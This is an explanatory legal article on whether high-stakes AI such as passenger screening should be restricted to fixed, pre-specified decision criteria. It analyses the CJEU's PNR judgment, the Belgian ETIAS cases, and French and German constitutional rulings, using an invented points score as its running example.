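# Should high-stakes AI be legally restricted to fixed, pre-specified decision criteria?

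## What would a law requiring fixed, pre-specified criteria demand?

Governments and companies use computer programs to help decide whom the police search at an airport, who receives a visa or a benefit, and who waits for trial in jail. A law requiring fixed, pre-specified criteria would make whoever runs such a program decide in advance what counts for or against a person, and would bar the program from changing those criteria by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, read such a requirement into the EU directive on airline booking data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Lawyers call this the PNR case, after the passenger name records (PNR data) that airlines hold and must pass to the authorities. Lawyers still disagree about how much the judgment forbids, partly because "fixed criteria" can mean at least four things.

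High-stakes decisions can deprive a person of liberty, health, income or the right to cross a border, and are made mainly in policing, border control, welfare benefits, bail, credit and medicine. An official often makes the final decision with the help of a program, and authorities sometimes cite the official's role when someone challenges the program. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Applicants in the higher levels faced more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations went to court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and never decided them, but it withdrew the tool before a hearing. Palmiotto argues that such a system can still violate rights, and points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The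 program did not make the final decision there either, yet thousands of families fell into debt after a risk assessment that the Dutch government later called institutionally racist. A law requiring fixed criteria would therefore have to cover programs that influence an official's decision as well as those that make the decision without one.

### Criteria, written rules and learned models

Decision criteria have three parts: the factors a system considers, the weight each factor gets, and the threshold at which the outcome changes. An invented passenger score contains all three. A border authority gives each traveller 2 points for booking late, 3 points for paying in cash and 2 points for flying a certain route. It adds up the points and flags anyone with 5 or more for a closer look by an officer. If L, C and R each stand for 1 when the fact is present and 0 when it is not, then:

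score = 2L + 3C + 2R, and the system flags the traveller if the score is 5 or more.

A traveller who booked late and paid in cash scores 5, so the system flags them. Someone who booked late on the suspect route but paid by card scores 4, so the system doesn't flag them. In effect, the system flags everyone who paid in cash and meets at least one of the other two conditions.

The factors are realistic. In a staff review of the PNR Directive, the European Commission (2020) described the directive's "pre-determined criteria" as search criteria based on criminal investigations and intelligence. Its example was a passenger who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route common in drug trafficking.

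Suppose experienced officers chose the three factors, argued about the numbers and wrote them down. The score is then a written rule, and the computer only does the adding.

The same table could also come out of a learned model, a program whose criteria or weights somebody fitted to data. The authority would gather records of passengers whom officers had searched, each labelled with whether the search found anything. A program would then try out combinations of factors, small whole-number weights and thresholds, and keep a short table that makes few mistakes on those records. Finding such a table is hard because the program must combine whole-number weights, few factors and good predictions, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of such methods. According to *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on learning points tables directly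 from data, experts made most older ones either without data or by fitting a statistical formula and then rounding its weights, partly by hand.

Points tables are also common outside airports. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces them to criminal justice work in the 1920s and includes a medical example, in which a patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension and minus 6 for being female. Practitioners like them because anyone can add up the points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) collects remarks to that effect from medicine, criminal justice and finance. A learned points table is an interpretable model, meaning a learned model simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. If the search produced 2, 3 and 2 points with a threshold of 5, the learned table would be identical to the officers' table, and travellers could not tell which one had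 flagged them.

Most learned models are much harder to read. The authority could train a model of 400 decision trees on the same records. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (did the passenger pay in cash? was the booking less than two days old?) in which every path ends in a number. The model adds up the numbers from all 400 trees and flags the passenger if the total passes a cut-off. It still has factors, weights and a threshold, in the sense that the same booking always produces the same total, but cash no longer has a single weight to list in a table. Paying in cash might raise the total for a one-way ticket, leave it unchanged for a family of four and lower it on a charter flight, and the trees contain thousands of such conditions. An officer could read any one tree in a minute, but that wouldn't explain why the model flagged the passenger.

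The legal definition of AI differs slightly from the category of learned models. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), expert systems that encode doctors' knowledge count as AI even though they learn nothing from data. Some very simple prediction programs are excluded, although they technically use machine learning. A law on fixed criteria would need its own definition, based on where the criteria came from and whether they can change.

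### Training and use

The European Commission distinguishes between a learned model's building phase and its use phase. Janneke Gerards describes the building phase in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023). During training, a programmer feeds the algorithm past cases and signals whether it has classified each one correctly, and the algorithm adjusts. After many repetitions, its predictions become accurate enough for someone to validate it and start using it.

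At that point the authority can either stop the learning and run a frozen model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed during use, or let the learning continue. Gerards notes that continued learning is attractive because training resembles taking a snapshot, new information about suspects and their habits keeps arriving, and a model that cannot adapt soon becomes outdated. The technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in AKIT's *continuous learning* glossary entry, defines continuous learning as incremental training during the operation phase. Courts tend to use "self-learning" for systems that can change their own criteria or weights while in use, though some readers take the term to cover all machine learning. The distinction matters because a model can get all its weights from machine learning and never change after it enters service.

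The passenger score could also learn while in use. If officers search several passengers who paid cash over the weekend and find nothing, the system might use those results on Monday night to lower the points for paying cash from 3 to 2, while the threshold stays at 5.

| Traveller | Monday (cash = 3) | Tuesday (cash = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Late booking, cash | 5, flagged | 4, passes |
| Cash, suspect route | 5, flagged | 4, passes |
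| Late booking, suspect route | 4, passes | 4, passes |
| All three | 7, flagged | 6, flagged |

The European Commission describes an adaptive system as one that may produce different results for the same inputs after it adapts. For example, a system might flag a passenger who booked late and paid cash, so that officers take him aside on Monday, but pass him with an identical booking on Tuesday. The change may well be an improvement, but no person decided on it. Unless the system keeps its old scoring tables, a judge who examines the score on Wednesday will find no reason for Monday's flag.

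### The two interests behind the requirement

Supporters of fixed criteria mostly appeal to two legal values. One is foreseeability, which means that people can tell in advance, to a reasonable degree, how the law will be applied to them. The Council of Europe's *Rule of Law Checklist* requires laws to be worded precisely enough for people to regulate their conduct. It adds that the degree of foreseeability required varies with the kind of law and is especially high in criminal legislation.

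Effective review means that the affected person and a court can examine the grounds of a decision and have an error corrected. For PNR data, the CJEU held that a flagged passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria themselves, and so must the passenger unless State security is at stake. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) repeats both requirements as advice to national authorities.

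### Four versions of the requirement

"Fixed" cannot sensibly mean permanent. The PNR Directive requires authorities to review their criteria regularly, and the CJEU added that they must update them as circumstances change, partly to reduce the number of innocent people flagged. The Council of Europe also warns that stability is not an end in itself. All four versions therefore let criteria change. They differ on who may change them, by what procedure, and what form the criteria must take. Each stronger version includes the demands of the weaker ones.

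The weakest version is the supervised-change rule, under which a system may change only if a person reviews and approves each change. It would forbid the overnight reweighting of the passenger score, but the same change would have been lawful if an officer had reviewed and approved the proposal to lower cash to 2 points before the first flight on Tuesday. The rule also allows opaque models, and retraining as often as staff can review the changes. Approval is a weaker check on some models than on others, because an officer can see exactly what has changed in a new points table but has only test results to go on when approving 400 new trees. This version is close to the wording of the PNR judgment, in which the Court objected to systems that can modify their criteria "without human intervention or review", though commentators dispute how far the ban extends.

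The frozen-model rule is stricter. It forbids any change to the model while it is in use and requires a new authorisation for each new version. An officer's signature on Monday night would no longer be enough. The authority would have to take the revised score back to whichever body approved the original, perhaps a regulator or a ministry, and use the old one in the meantime. The same restriction applies to written rules, so an official who quietly edited the officers' table in mid-season would break the frozen-model rule but satisfy the supervised-change rule. The frozen-model rule does allow opaque models, so the 400 trees would be permitted as long as nobody retrained them without new approval.

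The trees fail under the readable-criteria rule, which also requires the criteria and weights to be stated in a form that a person can read and apply. An officer, a judge or a traveller's lawyer could use the passenger score to work out the result for any booking on paper, but nobody could do that with the trees. The authority might instead offer a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the output ("cash payment contributed most to this flag"), but that does not state the criteria or let anyone work out the next case. The learned points table passes, because the rule does not restrict where the numbers come from. Readable criteria also need not be public. The CJEU accepted that an authority may keep the exact criteria from a passenger during the administrative procedure, so long as the passenger can understand how they work.

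The strictest version is the human-written rule, which requires people to choose the criteria from law and experience and forbids taking them from a model. The learned table would be unlawful even if every number in it matched the officers' table, which the rule allows.

| Form of the passenger score | Supervised-change rule | Frozen-model rule | Readable-criteria rule | Human-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
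| Written rule, chosen by officers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points table learned from data, then left alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opaque model of 400 trees, then left alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Points table that reweights itself overnight | No | No | No | No |

The self-adjusting table fails even the readable-criteria rule, although anybody could read it on any given day, because that rule includes the freeze.

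The human-written rule is the hardest of the four to enforce, because officials now gain experience largely through data. The PNR Directive lets the authorities analyse booking records to create or update their criteria. The European Commission gives the example of an analysis showing that drug traffickers favour a particular route, which officers then turn into a new targeting rule. An officer who reads those figures and gives the route 2 points has drawn on experience, while one who copies the 2 points from a learned table has broken the rule. On the strict wording, an officer also breaks the rule by adopting the learned table after finding that it agrees with twenty years of experience at the border. The finished table would look the same in all three cases, so an inspector would have to go through the drafting records to find out which had happened.

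## What did the Court of Justice decide in the PNR case?

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the country's passenger data law. Belgium had passed the law on 25 December 2016 to implement the EU's PNR Directive. Belgian procedure lets an association challenge a statute directly, without representing anyone the statute has harmed, so the case involved no flagged passenger and the judges considered screening in the abstract. In October 2019 the Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice, and fifteen governments submitted their views.

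The Grand Chamber of the CJEU ruled on 21 June 2022. It called the scheme a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic", but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly enough to fit the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For example, a member state may not screen every flight within the EU unless it faces a real terrorist threat. The court's remarks on self-learning systems are part of this narrow reading. The court was interpreting a phrase in the directive so that the directive could stand, and was not setting a general rule for AI.

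### How the directive screens passengers

Airlines send PNR data for every flight between the EU and a non-EU country to a member state's passenger information unit. Before the plane lands or takes off, the unit's computers check every passenger, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them. The directive allows the unit to compare bookings with databases, to find people the authorities are already looking for, and with "pre-determined criteria", to look for people nobody yet suspects. The invented passenger score would be a check of the second kind.

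The directive's wording was loose, referring only to "relevant" databases. The CJEU observed that, under this wording, a unit could use bookings to search the intelligence services' files and build a detailed profile of someone merely because they intended to fly. The court therefore limited checks of bookings to databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have put under alert.

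A positive result from either check is only a "hit". An officer in the unit then reviews it, and the unit passes it to the police or another competent authority only if the review confirms it, at which point the directive calls it a "match". The CJEU cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, in which at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were found on review to be false positives. This figure combines database hits with criteria hits, so it is not the error rate of the criteria alone, and a high share of false hits is normal when very few travellers are criminals. The court accepted that errors on this scale make the scheme less suitable for its purpose, but upheld it because the screening had already identified some dangerous passengers and because officers could catch the mistakes on review.

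### Where the phrase came from

The Court had already ruled on preset criteria before the PNR case. Irion (2022), in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, treats the judgment as the Court's second review of a PNR scheme. The first was Opinion 1/15 (2017), on a planned agreement to send passenger data to Canada. The Court held there that how intrusive the analysis is depends essentially on the "pre-determined models and criteria" and the databases it uses. It also reasoned that applying such models to unverified booking data will always produce some errors. It therefore required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. The Court repeated these requirements in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French rules on the automated analysis of phone and internet data.

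Opinion 1/15 refers to "models" as well as criteria, while the PNR Directive mentions only criteria. A government that wanted to use a learned model could argue from this, though not very strongly, that the Court had never objected to models as such, provided somebody fixed them beforehand. In 2017 the judges may well have used "models" to mean typical travel patterns that an analyst had drawn up, and neither the directive nor Opinion 1/15 defines the term.

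Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who gave the Court a non-binding opinion before it ruled, brought machine learning into the case. The CJEU's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19 Ligue des droits humains* (2022), reports that he thought automated processing of everybody's booking data was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection, but that storing all of it in identifiable form was not, unless there was a serious threat. According to a Verfassungsblog post (2022) published the next day, he also wanted to exclude at least some machine-learning systems from the pre-determined criteria because they lack transparency. The Court cited the same point of his Opinion in two consecutive paragraphs and drew a different argument from it each time.

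### Paragraph 194: the word "pre-determined"

The directive says that the criteria must be pre-determined. In paragraph 194, the CJEU concluded from this wording that the directive excludes "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')" which can modify the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If a program can rewrite its criteria after the screening has begun, nobody determined them beforehand. On any reading, this excludes the passenger score that overnight lowers its own points for cash.

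It is much less clear what else the ruling prohibits. The words "machine learning" stand in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same thing, and a comma separates them from the clause about modifying criteria. With the comma, the clause can be read as a description of machine learning in general. On that reading, the Court holds that every learned model is unlawful here because machine learning rewrites its own criteria. That would be a factual mistake, since the 400 trees do not change once the authority stops training them. The clause can also be read as a limit, so that only learning systems that can change themselves in use are unlawful. The French text has the comma too, so comparing the languages does not settle which reading is right.

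The English version of the judgment also differs from the French, which was the language of the case. In English, the forbidden system changes itself "without human intervention or review", while the French says "sans intervention et contrôle humains", with "and" in place of "or". Suppose the score reweights itself every night and an officer reviews the changes at the end of each month. Under the English wording, the authority could say the ban does not apply because there is human review. The French wording suggests that a person must both take part in the change and check it, so a monthly review would hardly be enough. The supervised-change rule would satisfy both versions if the approval comes before the change takes effect.

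The argument from wording also rests on only one term, "pre-determined", in one directive. A court would have no textual basis for applying it to a law on welfare fraud or visas that did not use that term.

### Paragraph 195: opacity and the right to a remedy

Paragraph 195 would apply more widely, because it relies on Article 47 of the Charter, the right to an effective remedy before a court, which binds member states whenever they implement EU law. AI technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a given passenger. An officer who cannot find out the reason cannot properly review the flag, and neither can those who monitor the lawfulness of the system. The passenger may then lose the right to an effective remedy as well, and the CJEU emphasised that such a passenger could no longer challenge the result as discriminatory.

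In the English text of the CJEU judgment, the Court warns that the technology could make the officers' individual review "redundant". That is an odd word for the harm, because it suggests that the program would be so good that nobody needed to check it. In the French text, the Court warns that the review could lose its "effet utile", or practical effect, which means that officers would still carry it out, but only as a formality.

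With the passenger score, an officer sees that a traveller has 5 points, 2 for booking late and 3 for paying in cash. She can ask about both, and may learn that he bought the ticket at an airport counter the morning after his father died, with the money he had on him. If the 400 trees had flagged the same man, she would see only a total and a cut-off. She could still search his file for something suspicious, but that would be a new investigation, and she could not check the reasoning that led to him.

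Much of the later disagreement arises because paragraphs 194 and 195 do not cover the same systems. Paragraph 195 begins with "such technology", which refers to the self-learning systems of paragraph 194. But in paragraph 195 the Court objects to opacity, which has little to do with whether a system keeps learning.

| System | Changes its own criteria (para. 194) | Too opaque to explain a flag (para. 195) |
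|---|---|---|
| Points table that reweights itself overnight | Yes | No, if it keeps its old versions |
| 400 trees, left alone | No | Yes |
| 400 trees, retrained every night without review | Yes | Yes |
| Learned points table, left alone | No | No |

Only the retrained trees clearly fall under both arguments, and they are probably what the judges had in mind. The reasoning of paragraph 195 applies to a frozen but opaque model, but the prohibition in paragraph 194, read as a limit, does not. The Court also hedged, writing that the reason for a hit "might be impossible" to understand and that the technology "may" deprive people of a remedy. An authority that could show why its program had flagged each passenger would have an answer to the objection in paragraph 195, though not necessarily to the one in paragraph 194.

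### What the Court demanded of fixed criteria

Most of this part of the judgment, from paragraph 196 to 212, is about criteria that nobody would call AI. An authority that writes its own points table without any computer involvement must still meet many requirements.

When officials draw up the criteria, the directive forbids them to use a person's race or ethnicity, politics, beliefs, union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The CJEU extended this to indirect discrimination, so neutrally worded criteria are also unlawful if they put people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The 2 points for a suspect route could fail on this ground if most people who fly the route belong to one ethnic group. The Court pointed the authorities instead towards what people do when they prepare and make a journey, where the authorities' findings and experience suggest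 a link with terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must single out people who might reasonably be suspected of such an offence, and the offence must have at least an indirect connection with air travel.

The criteria must also take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. The passenger score in its present form would fail this requirement because it can only add points. To comply, the authority might subtract 3 points from anyone who has flown the same route every month for years. A regular commuter who once books late and pays in cash would then drop from 5 points to 2. The judges thought such factors would make the criteria more reliable and keep them proportionate.

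Other duties apply once the computer produces a hit. The unit must give its officers clear, objective standards for reviewing hits, so that they treat similar cases alike. The reviewing officer must check whether the person may really be involved in a relevant offence and whether the screening produced a discriminatory result. The unit may pass the name on only if the review finds a reasonable suspicion, and it must document the whole process, including the officer's part. The police and other authorities that receive a name may not take a decision that seriously affects someone based on the automated result alone. If the officer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the officer's conclusion prevails.

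The Court objected to automatic refusals before it considered AI. In a speech on automated decisions, Biltgen (2024), a judge who sat in the PNR case, recalled an earlier ruling against Spain that involved no machine learning. Spanish authorities had turned away relatives of EU citizens solely because another state had entered them in the Schengen Information System, a shared database of alerts. The authorities did not know the reason for the alerts. The Court held that this was unlawful and said that the state that issued the alert should supply the information needed to judge how serious the threat was.

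Lastly, a passenger's right to understand the criteria and a court's right to examine them extend to the standards officers use when they review a hit. The CJEU added that the unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and that the national supervisory authority may inspect and audit them. Passengers who never learn they were flagged will not sue, so in practice the data protection officer and the supervisory authority may be the only outsiders who ever see the criteria.

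### Four readings of the ban

Elif Kuşkonmaz, a legal scholar, reads the judgment as a de facto ban on machine learning in passenger screening. Paragraph 180 also supports this reading, because the CJEU said there that national law may not use methods for the advance check that the directive does not expressly mention. The directive mentions databases and pre-determined criteria. A learned model is not a database, so it is allowed only if it counts as a set of pre-determined criteria. If the ban covers everything that comes out of machine learning, it amounts to the human-written rule, and the authority would have to discard a learned points table even if it were identical to the officers' own. It is hard to find a reason for that result in the judgment, because a learned table does not change on its own and is not opaque. The directive even lets the units analyse booking data to create new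 criteria.

Christian Thönnes, in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads paragraphs 194 and 195 more narrowly, as a qualified ban that the right system could avoid. Such a system would presumably need a human in charge of every change and a way to show why it had flagged someone. This amounts to the supervised-change rule plus a duty to give reasons. The learned points table would pass easily. The 400 trees would pass only if somebody could reconstruct the reason for each flag, and courts would then have to decide how good a reconstruction needs to be.

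Janneke Gerards, writing on Verfassungsblog (2023), calls paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" but says it seems to mean that authorities may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. According to another passage in the same Verfassungsblog debate, the exact scope of the ban is debatable, and only the insistence on meaningful human intervention is clear. Gerards also doubts how much a ban would achieve, because it may merely move the bias from the program to the people who write the criteria. This objection applies mainly to the human-written rule, because an officer who gives a route 2 points out of prejudice still complies fully with that rule. It is weaker against the readable-criteria rule, since anyone who can read the table can at least see the 2 points and ask about them. On Gerards's reading, a learned table would be lawful if the authority met the conditions,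 but the judges did not say what they are.

Douwe Korff, a specialist in data protection law, goes further than the Court on opacity. In his view, a black box that decides about people breaches the essence of the right to a remedy. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a state may limit a fundamental right if the limit is necessary and proportionate, but it must always respect the essence of the right. If Korff is correct, no gain in security or accuracy could justify the 400 trees, frozen or not, while the learned points table would be acceptable. His position is close to the readable-criteria rule and leaves no room for exceptions. The Court discussed essence only for the rights to privacy and data protection, and found that the directive left the essence of both intact.

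| Reading | Closest version of the requirement | Learned points table, left alone | 400 trees, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| De facto ban (Kuşkonmaz) | Human-written rule | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Qualified ban (Thönnes) | Supervised-change rule, with reasons for each flag | Lawful | Lawful if the reasons can be shown |
| Strict conditions (Gerards) | Between supervised change and readable criteria | Lawful under conditions | Doubtful |
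| Breach of essence (Korff) | Readable-criteria rule | Lawful | Unlawful |

None of the four matches the frozen-model rule, and the judgment gives little support for requiring a new authorisation for each change. Under the directive, the passenger information units set and revise the criteria themselves, together with the police and other authorities that use the results. The CJEU required independent approval when the police ask for the stored data of particular passengers, and held that a unit is too close to the police to give it, but it did not require such approval for changes to the criteria.

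The supervised-change rule is therefore the safest minimum to draw from the case. A court that takes the remedy argument seriously will probably require more, because it has to examine the criteria and how the program works, and it could do very little with 400 trees and an officer's signature. It is unclear whether good reasons for each individual flag would be enough, or whether the authority would have to produce criteria that a person can read and apply. The human-written rule depends on the broadest reading of an ambiguous sentence, and the Court's reference to the "experience acquired" by the authorities does not rule out experience gained by analysing data. Courts in France and Germany have also ruled on self-learning systems, under their own constitutions.

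### Belgium and the travel authorisation case

The case then returned to Belgium's Constitutional Court, which issued ruling 131/2023 on 12 October 2023. The ruling also affected legislation outside airline data. In 2024 Belgium passed a law for another EU screening scheme, and the government later told the Court that it had drafted the articles on officials' access to databases with the ruling in mind.

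The new scheme is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will require foreigners who need no visa to obtain permission online before they travel to the EU. A central computer compares each application with EU, Europol and Interpol records and with a set of "screening rules". If it finds no match, it grants permission automatically. If it finds one, officials at a central unit check the match within twelve hours of receiving the application. Unless they find that the match is false, a national unit decides the case by hand. The national unit must give reasons for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal.

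In October 2024 the Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law that set up the national ETIAS unit. One of its complaints closely followed paragraphs 194 and 195 of the PNR judgment. It argued that because the ETIAS screening rules involve artificial intelligence, the criteria are not set in advance and applicants may be unable to find out what they are. The government replied that this complaint challenged the EU regulation itself, which a Belgian court has no power to annul.

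The Cour constitutionnelle, in *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), agreed with the government on this point. It declared the challenge to the article on screening rules inadmissible and did not examine whether the rules use AI. Its description of the rules does not suggest a self-learning system. An algorithm compares the application with risk indicators, each a combination of data such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The European Commission specifies the risks, using statistics and evidence from the member states. The central unit then defines the indicators, assesses them before and after use, and revises or deletes them after consulting a screening board.

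If ETIAS works as the regulation prescribes, it would satisfy the supervised-change rule and probably the readable-criteria rule. Whether it would satisfy the human-written rule depends on how the central unit derives the indicators from the statistics. Fixed criteria can still be troubling. In the PNR case the Court steered the authorities towards criteria about what passengers do, whereas the ETIAS indicators describe who applicants are and where they live. The regulation forbids indicators based on sex or age alone, or on information that reveals race or religion, among other things, but nationality and home town can stand in for ethnic origin.

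The Belgian judges did refer one question to the CJEU, which registered it as Case C-846/25 on 17 December 2025. They asked whether the definition of a "security risk" in the ETIAS regulation states the purpose of the data processing precisely enough to comply with the Charter and the EU's data protection rules. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026), quotes the definition as "the risk of a threat to public policy, internal security or international relations" of a member state. The question does not mention artificial intelligence, screening rules or pre-determined criteria. eucrim's *Case C-846/25*, an entry in an online collection of EU criminal law cases, lists "Screening by artificial intelligence without predefined assessment criteria" among the subjects of the case, but that was one of the Ligue's complaints and is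 not part of the question.

The Cour constitutionnelle was not convinced that the definition is too vague. It pointed out that the Commission has to spell out the risks in further legal acts, so officials do not have unlimited discretion, and that the European Court of Human Rights tolerates less clarity in laws on national security than in other laws. But only the CJEU can rule on the validity of an EU regulation, so the Belgian judges had to refer the question to it. The case was still pending in May 2026.

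The answer could still affect fixed criteria. In the PNR case, the judges could test the criteria against a closed list of purposes (fighting terrorist offences and serious crime) and require each criterion to serve them. "International relations" is much vaguer. Even if an indicator stayed the same for years and was written in words any applicant could follow, a court would struggle to decide whether it was relevant to a risk that the law had hardly defined.

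## Have other courts ruled the same way?

Other courts have only partly ruled the same way. In 2018, four years before the PNR judgment, France's Constitutional Council restricted algorithms that rewrite their own rules, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did the same for police software in 2023. Neither court imposed a general ban on learned models. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States have also limited automated judgments about people, as has the CJEU in a case about credit scores. Their reasons, however, mostly apply equally to written rules.

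### France: decisions by algorithm alone

In May 2018 a group of French senators challenged a data protection bill before it became law. The bill allowed public authorities to make individual decisions, such as refusing a benefit, on the basis of an algorithm alone. According to paragraph 66 of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the senators argued that self-learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so the administration would be unable to know the rules behind its own decisions. The French constitution gives the power to make regulations mainly to the prime minister, and the senators argued that an administration gives that power away when it lets a program define its own rules. Regulations also have to be public, and they argued that the administration cannot publish rules that nobody can determine in advance.

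The Council upheld the bill but read limits into it. In paragraph 69, it held that an authority may use an algorithm to assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined in advance, so the administration had not given away any power. Under paragraph 71, the controller must also keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the controller checks and validates the revisions.

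This is almost exactly the supervised-change rule. The controller can approve a change without anyone else's permission, so nothing here supports the frozen-model rule.

The duty to explain, from which the Council derived the ban, could reach further than the ban itself. A benefits office that used a frozen model of 400 trees would find it just as hard to give a detailed and intelligible account of a refusal. This is an inference, since the decision does not mention frozen models, but a rejected applicant could argue it.

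In paragraph 70, the Conseil constitutionnel listed the bill's other conditions. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and describe the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. An official who hears an appeal within the administration may not rely on the algorithm alone either, and a court can demand to see the algorithm's characteristics. No decision may be based solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

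The French ban on self-revising rules applies only to administrative decisions that rest solely on an algorithm. It does not apply if an official reads the score and signs the refusal. It would not have covered a French version of the Home Office's visa tool, nor would it cover a PNR hit, because an officer reviews the hit before anyone acts on it.

The Council has since returned to algorithms several times. The case file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023) lists four earlier decisions on algorithms, from 2003, 2018, 2019 and 2020. In the 2020 case, about university admissions, the Council held that each university must publish the criteria it used to examine applications, but only after the national admissions round. Publishing them then helps rejected applicants who want to sue, but it is too late to help anyone decide how to apply.

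In the 2023 case, the Council reviewed a law authorising a trial, for the Paris Olympics, of software that analyses footage of large events and alerts staff to certain incidents. The law allowed the software to use machine learning if the training data were relevant and representative. It banned facial recognition, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. The Council upheld the trial, partly because the law kept the software's development, use and any later changes under human control at all times. It thus applied something close to the supervised-change rule to a system that could not make decisions on its own.

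The law required the incidents to be specified in advance, such as an abandoned bag or a surge in a crowd. Nobody had to write down how the software recognises an abandoned bag in a picture, and probably nobody could. The French judges accepted a model with unreadable weights because people had chosen what it should look for. In April 2025 the Council struck down an extension of the trial, but only because the clause was unrelated to the transport bill parliament had attached it to.

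### Germany: a ban that depends on danger

*Automated data analysis* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) examined software that German police were already using daily. The state of Hesse had bought Gotham from the US company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. It linked the police's own databases with phone records and data from seized phones, and officers used it to look for connections between people, places and objects. About 2,100 people had access. The police used it in roughly 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to try to prevent future crimes rather than avert a danger. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but had not yet applied it.

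The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say in how others use data about them. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that automated analysis interferes with this right even if the police collected the data lawfully. The more data the police analyse and the more powerful their methods are, the stronger the justification they need. A serious interference requires an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. The police must have facts that show roughly what might happen, that it would happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved. If a parliament wants to let the police analyse data before that point, it must write narrow limits on the data and the methods into the statute.

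The court regarded self-learning systems as potentially among the most intrusive methods. An ordinary program applies search profiles that officers have worked out, but a self-learning system can refine those profiles or create new ones, and its results may become harder and harder to check. On this last point, the judges cited paragraph 195 of the PNR judgment, which deals with opacity. They still allowed police to use such systems, but required special procedural safeguards to make up for the weaker scrutiny. But if a statute lets police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, it must explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

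For example, if the police had good evidence that two known men planned to attack a railway station this month, they could use a learning system to search their files for accomplices, as long as the law provided the safeguards. But the law would have to bar them from using it just to predict who in the city might commit a burglary next winter.

A self-learning system would still be excluded even if an officer approved each change, which is enough under the French rule. Parliament must also define the basic features of the permitted methods. It may leave technical details to the authorities, but they must set out their criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. The Bundesverfassungsgericht required publication because people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and the courts never get the chance to clarify a vague statute case by case.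 A police force that wanted to use a method outside the published limits would need new rules first, which brings the German position close to the frozen-model rule.

It could be stricter still, because the court used "self-learning" as loosely as the CJEU had. It introduced self-learning systems with the words "i.e. artificial intelligence or AI". Taken literally, this would exclude the 400 frozen trees and perhaps even the learned points table, since a program created the profile. But the next paragraph contrasts self-learning systems with "deterministic" ones, which cannot evolve independently and have rigidly programmed functions. The frozen trees fit neither description well, because they do not evolve but nobody programmed their conditions.

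The German court also warned that even a system with fixed rules can be complex and largely beyond scrutiny by its users and the people it affects. A program might match a name against one database, search the next for every phone number it finds there, and repeat this through several more. Each step may be simple, yet an officer reading the final result may have no idea why a man who once witnessed a car accident now appears beside a suspect. A legislature that permits such intrusive methods has to provide legal protection against their misuse, even though their rules are fixed.

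Hamburg's lawmakers had replaced "data analysis" with "data interpretation", mainly to signal that no intelligent or self-learning algorithm would evaluate the content, but this wording falls well short of explicitly excluding such algorithms. The Bundesverfassungsgericht declared the crime-prevention powers of both Hamburg and Hesse unconstitutional. Hamburg's power was void at once, while Hesse could keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The judges did not decide which safeguards would be enough for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently.

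### What German lawmakers did next

German parliaments mostly treated the judgment as instructions for writing new police laws. Bäuerle (2026) points out in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that the court had demanded repairs instead of rejecting the tool, as it had in almost three dozen earlier rulings on the information powers of security authorities. A wave of federal and state legislation followed. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) cannot understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the limits the court described in such detail.

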